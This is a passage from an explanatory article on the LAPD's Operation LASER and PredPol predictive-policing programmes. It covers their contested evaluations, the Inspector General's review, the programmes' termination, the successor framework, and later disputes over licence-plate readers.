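The effect shrank when the researchers added six more months of data. Gamero and Swatt reported a reduction of about two violent crimes a month over 16 months, which was still statistically significant, but the declines in homicide and robbery no longer were. The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on two months: August 2012, when homicides reached their highest monthly level since the launch, and September, when robberies did.

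In January 2018, JSS, the department's research partner, still credited LASER with the 56 percent fall in homicides that police cited during the campaign. The figure compares two years in one Area, Newton, which had 36 homicides in 2011 and 16 in 2012. The firm's own longer analysis had not found a significant effect on homicide nearly five years earlier.

A second study, Uchida and Swatt's *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (2013), came closer to separating the effects of the program's two parts. It compared Newton's reporting districts, small units similar to police beats, with districts in other Areas. The Chronic Offender program covered all of Newton, while the extra patrols covered only the hotspot corridors. According to *Neighborhood*, a research summary from the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, gun crime fell by an additional 7.2 percent a month in districts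 with both parts. For districts with only the offender program, the companion entry, *Individuals*, reports a 2 percent decline that was not statistically significant and rates the result "No evidence of effect."

The simplest explanation is that the patrols produced the effect. The study could not confirm this because no district had the patrols without the list. Evidence-Based Policing Matrix notes that the list might have helped when officers concentrated on a few streets. The study also covered only the first ten months, when the time-series results had looked strongest.

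Both authors worked for JSS, which had helped design LASER and received nearly half of its grant money. Seven of the first study's ten authors were LAPD employees. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the researchers themselves reported the weaker 16-month figures. But no independent researcher had tested the program before the department extended it to more than half the city. The Inspector General knew of no other studies of LASER in Newton or elsewhere.

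The Inspector General's own figures for 2017 and 2018 were no more encouraging. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them, while police time in the zones rose by 5 percent. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 Areas and the same or worse in the other six. Changes in crime did not closely match changes in police time. In the last quarter of 2018, police time in the zones was down 17 percent from a year earlier, but violent crime was still down 9 percent. In the program's favor, violent crime fell by at least 3 percent in all but one of the Areas where police time in the zones rose by more than 10 percent.

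Even the measure of police time was unreliable. Half of the 138,498 hours recorded in 2018 came from empty parked cars, which the department counted because they made police more visible. Three zones contained police facilities, and cars parked there may have contributed up to a third of the total. The Inspector General removed the parked hours in those zones before comparing dosage with crime, but he still warned against drawing strong conclusions. At the National Academies workshop, Sarah Brayne said the effectiveness of LASER and two comparable programs elsewhere was largely unknown, because police had applied them inconsistently and collected too little data.

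The review found similar problems with PredPol, the property-crime software. The department's two systems for tracking PredPol patrols disagreed widely. For Harbor, one recorded nine hours in a year and the other recorded 373. About 74 percent of police visits to PredPol's forecast locations in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. Many of these were probably just cars driving past.

### What the Inspector General recommended

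Smith did not recommend abolishing either program. If the department continued to list people, he wanted formal rules, approved by the Police Commission, that would:

- state the program's goals, the crimes it targeted and how analysts should select people;
- drop the minimum number of people per list;
- tell people they were on it and let them appeal;
- explain when to remove someone and limit how often officers could contact them.

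The Inspector General suggested restricting the program to high-risk people on parole or probation whose terms already allowed police searches. He also suggested that the database record each person's race and when and why police listed them. He said LAPD areas should keep their bulletins and use only wording approved by the City Attorney, and that the department should train staff and audit the results.

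For the place-based programs, the Inspector General asked for written rules on choosing zones and Anchor Points, and asked that zones exclude police stations. He also called for regular public reports and independent evaluations, and asked the department to consider seeking the public's views before introducing another data-driven program.

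## How LASER ended and what replaced it

The department had already stopped using its list of Chronic Offenders when Smith presented his review. Police Chief Michel Moore suspended the bulletins and the database behind them in August 2018, the same month the Police Commission ordered the review, but the LASER Zones stayed in operation. The public did not find out about the suspension until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). For seven months the Coalition continued its campaign and its lawsuit over the bulletins, apparently unaware that officers were no longer supposed to use them.

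Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* links the suspension to an uproar among civil liberties and privacy groups. Smith's findings can't have prompted it, because his office had barely started work.

### The memo and the meeting

On April 5, 2019, Moore responded to the review in a five-page memo to the Commission, announcing that the department would permanently drop the Chronic Offender Bulletins. Officers would instead work from descriptions of suspects in reported crimes. The department would stop ranking people by points, but officers would still look more closely at those who had recently left custody or had committed similar crimes before.

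Moore wanted to keep the place-based programs but rework them. He proposed exploring "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, the size of the boxes PredPol already marked and much smaller than a typical LASER Zone. He also planned "precision policing" manuals for the department's four bureaus, due that summer, with central oversight from its Office of Operations. That would have addressed one of Smith's main complaints, that each Area ran LASER in its own way.

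Shouting protesters in the audience repeatedly interrupted the Commission's discussion of the memo on April 9. Moore told the commissioners that the bulletins "did not bear the types of results" that would justify continuing them, given the criticism and the doubts about their fairness, MyNewsLA reported.

Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not also "push the pause button" on the place-based tools until it had evaluated them, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage, and promised a manual with "fair and defendable" rules. Bonner compared this to "working on your car as it drives down the highway." Moore offered to drop terms such as "Anchor Point," which he thought undermined residents' dignity, but he wanted the department to keep analyzing hot spots in some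 form.

Hamid Khan of the Coalition told the commissioners that the offered change in vocabulary would not change the program's results. He made the same objection to the phrase "precision policing" in ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations* (2019). Graduate students from the University of California, Los Angeles, attacked the research behind PredPol because the anthropologist Jeff Brantingham had both co-created the software and evaluated it. LASER's evaluations had the same weakness. The commissioners ordered the department to report back on PredPol.

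Moore also told the meeting that data-driven programs had led to the lowest crime rates in years. Low citywide crime is weak evidence that these programs reduced it. Smith had just reported that violent crime fell almost as much outside the LASER Zones as inside them, and Moore had conceded that the bulletins had not produced good enough results.

### The decision to end the whole program

On April 10, the day after the meeting, Moore and other department leaders decided to end all of LASER, including its zones. The Los Angeles Times reported the decision on April 12. Josh Rubenstein, the department's chief spokesman, said it wanted to reassess the data, which was "inconsistent," and added, "We're pulling back." Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith called the decision a recognition that the programs had "eroded public trust," and thanked community members who had long raised concerns.

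Jamie Garcia of the Coalition welcomed the end of the zones but said there had been a "complete" failure to investigate the program. "The fight is not over," she said. Khan wanted to know what LASER had done to the neighborhoods where it operated.

Inconsistent data was a problem, but it doesn't explain the timing. Moore had known of Smith's findings for about a month and was still arguing for reworking the zones on April 9. The obvious change by the next day was that commissioners had challenged him in public. Rubenstein acknowledged that police leaders had taken commissioners' and the public's concerns into account, so his explanation is compatible with Goldsmith's.

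The decision committed the department to very little. Rubenstein said the department still planned to use data tools to fight crime and was considering its options.

### The end of PredPol

PredPol lasted another year. In a memo of April 15, 2020, Moore blamed the city's financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, which had led the mayor to freeze new contracts and order departments to cut spending. "Therefore, the Department will immediately discontinue the use of PredPol," he wrote, as quoted in Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020). Khan rejected that explanation, telling BuzzFeed News that the decision resulted from organizing and that "this was clearly the community rising up."

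The freeze explains the timing well but does not fully explain why PredPol was cut, since Moore had defended it as useful to officers a year earlier. By the time of the freeze, the software had become easier to cut because the Inspector General had been unable to establish that it worked and the Coalition had made it controversial.

### Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing

That same month, the department introduced a new framework, Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. Ten LAPD officers wrote its guidebook, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in April 2020. The framework has three goals, which are to increase trust between police and the public, reduce crime, and help victims.

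| Feature | Operation LASER | The 2020 framework |
|---|---|---|
| People | The 12 highest scorers in each Area, plus back-ups | People under supervision after a conviction, with no score and no set number |
| Places | LASER Zones and Anchor Points | Neighborhood Engagement Areas and "micro-geographic locations" |
| Software | Palantir, crime maps and vehicle locators | Palantir, crime maps and officer locators |
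| Reporting | Units reported on listed people every two weeks | Quarterly reports to commanders, with some charts for the public |
| Appeals | None | A check of the database if someone contests an enforcement action |

The biggest change was in which people police singled out. Each Area was to identify people on parole, probation or post-release county supervision for a violent crime, or for a property crime that particularly worried the Area's commander, and police would supervise them within the terms of their release. Smith had suggested a similar limit. Recent arrests alone no longer qualified someone, as they could under LASER. Police could still pursue anyone who was the subject of a warrant or against whom detectives had probable cause.

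LASER was meant for violent offenders, but the framework also covers property crime. The guidebook gives the example of an Area with a surge in car thefts, where police should consider checking on local residents under supervision who have convictions for car theft. The example does not require evidence linking any of them to the new thefts.

The framework addresses places at two scales. A Neighborhood Engagement Area is a location where crime has risen over the past year. A micro-geographic location is one or two street segments, 500 to 1,000 feet long, and may include a bar, liquor store or bus stop, the sort of place known as an Anchor Point under LASER. Officers look for trash, graffiti, encampments, loitering and poor lighting, analyze how these contribute to crime, choose a response and assess it with residents. For graffiti in a dark alley, Hackman and colleagues suggest street lights,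 visible cameras and a new exit from a nearby skate park, so that young people disperse along the main street. But the teams may also include gang and narcotics units.

Analysts looking for hot spots are supposed to use "only" four kinds of data: the type of incident, its location, its date and time, and the day of the week. But a fifth item on the same list allows "any other necessary elements for investigations or operations," such as information about suspects, which removes most of the restriction.

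Much of LASER's organization also survived. The framework merged the Crime Intelligence Detail, which had drawn up the lists, with the crime analysts to form an Area Crime & Community Intelligence Center in every Area. Staff still read field interview cards and arrest reports every day, and can still search Palantir and CalGangs, the state's gang database. Supervisors still check that officers spend enough time in the chosen places, a measure called "dosage" under LASER.

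Smith had asked for independent evaluations, but the framework has the department's own Office of Operations measure its effectiveness. The appeals procedure is also narrower than the one he recommended. If someone disputes an enforcement action based on a warrant, parole or probation record, officers will verify the record and, where appropriate, issue a clearance document. This helps people whom a database wrongly shows as wanted, but gives people whose records are correct no way to challenge the decision to single them out. The department also did not promise to tell people that an Area had selected them.

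### The dispute over continuity

The department presented these changes as a break with heavy-handed enforcement. Hackman and colleagues warn that suppression alone can leave neighborhoods feeling "over-policed, singled out, and unnerved." The department said commanders would be accountable for public trust as well as crime figures, and that smaller target areas would mean less policing of everyone else.

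The guidebook also provides some of the best evidence for continuity. It traces the framework to data-driven strategies that began in 2009 with money from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, and credits this approach with ten years of falling crime. The passage does not name LASER, but LASER was the program that came out of that funding. Detective David Gamero, who co-wrote the guidebook, had co-presented LASER's early results from Newton in 2013.

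The Coalition set out its objections in its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020), which Khan sent to the Police Commission on July 14. He described the offender-based part as "a reorganization of the Chronic Offender program" and the micro-locations as relabeled hot spots. He also cited a recent scandal in which LAPD officers falsified field interview cards, which were among the records the new centers would rely on.

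Khan also challenged the research the department cited. The department had claimed that supervising selected people significantly reduces crime, but as Khan pointed out, the Bureau of Justice Statistics study it cited only tracks how often former prisoners are arrested again. He also argued that a rearrest partly reflects whom police choose to watch, a point that applies equally to LASER's early results. His complaint that the "recent" research on small hot spots dated from 2011 or earlier was less fair. It applies to one review the department cited, but the guidebook also cites a 2018 National Academies volume.

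Another of the letter's claims rests on the Coalition's maps of police hot-spot data from 2015 and 2018, which show hot spots around the borders of Skid Row but never inside it. Khan interpreted this as a quarantine, in which visible policing showed residents where they were not welcome. The maps can't show that police intended this. They are also hard to reconcile with the argument that crime data keeps sending officers back to the most heavily policed neighborhoods, because Skid Row would then have been full of hot spots.

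In a letter, the Coalition demanded that the Commission stop the framework, cancel the Palantir contract and end all policing based on lists of offenders or marked locations. The letter contrasted Los Angeles with Santa Cruz, another California city, which had banned predictive policing the month before. The Coalition wanted an answer within two weeks, but Los Angeles kept the framework.

In November 2021 the Coalition published *Automating Banishment*. More than two dozen people worked on it over 15 months, according to WRAP's *Los Angeles, CA. AUTOMATING BANISHMENT* (2021). The report connected data-driven policing to real estate development and what it called settler colonialism. If the purpose of policing is to clear people from valuable land, the details of any one program matter less, because dropping a points formula changes the method but not the purpose. This thesis also makes it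 hard to test the claim that LASER continued, since almost any form of patrol could count as LASER under another name.

What police were authorized to do changed more for some parts of LASER than for others. The department stopped scoring people who were under no supervision. It continued its work in marked places, with smaller boundaries and more emphasis on physical repairs, and its analysts kept most of their tools. Architecture of Surveillance, the Coalition's reference site, describes the replacement framework as LASER "renamed and reorganized," which is fair for the places and the analysts but overstated for the list of scored people.

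### What became of the records

There is no known public account of what the department did with the database of 637 people after it stopped using it. LAPD's index of official notices, *OCOP 2019 Docs*, includes one titled "Chronic Offender Bulletin" dated December 20, 2019, so the department was still issuing official instructions about the bulletins eight months after LASER ended. Even if the department deleted the database, the arrest reports and field interview cards used to compile it could have remained in other police systems.

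There is no sign that the department, when it closed the program, contacted the people on the list who had never received a letter or a visit. Many of them may still not know they were on it.

### Flock cameras and the position in 2026

It is unclear how far the LAPD still relies on LASER's methods. The 2020 guidebook names Palantir as a working tool, and an undated entry in Architecture of Surveillance states that the framework remains in use. Neither source establishes whether Areas were compiling lists of supervised people in 2026 or using Palantir to do it.

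The Coalition's main fight that year was over automated license plate readers, cameras that record passing cars. In a 2020 letter, Khan had named them among the tools LASER depended on. Flock Safety's readers also capture a car's make, model and color, which lets police search for where a driver has been.

In February 2024 the Coalition requested every agreement between the LAPD and Flock. It sued the city in 2026, alleging that the department had produced only one expired document from 2025, even though the LAPD and Flock had shared data and equipment for at least seven years. The Coalition accused police of hiding the terms until a major agreement came up for renewal in July, according to FOX 11's *LAPD sued over Flock Safety license plate cameras*. The LAPD declined to comment on the lawsuit. It was unknown how many Flock cameras the department could search or how much data reached federal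 agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

The department let its agreement with Flock lapse that July. Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said the department wanted stronger protections for the data (Police1, *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections*, 2026). On July 14, three days after the department announced that it had stopped working with Flock, the Police Commission suspended deployment of the cameras until there was more oversight and public input (MyNewsLA, *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks*, 2026). But the department was still negotiating a new contract with the company later that month (Barajas, *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?*, 2026).

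The Coalition did not treat the lapse as a victory. In August it announced in its *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026) that it would expand its campaign against data-driven policing to real-time crime centers, where police combine license plate records and other live data.

By then the department was close to finding another supplier. In September the Commission approved its pilot of plate readers from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and body cameras. Two City Council members, Hugo Soto-Martinez and Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson, moved to have the council review the decision (MyNewsLA, *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts*, 2026). On October 27 the council voted 9 to 6 to veto the pilot, but a veto needed ten votes, so the pilot went ahead (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026).
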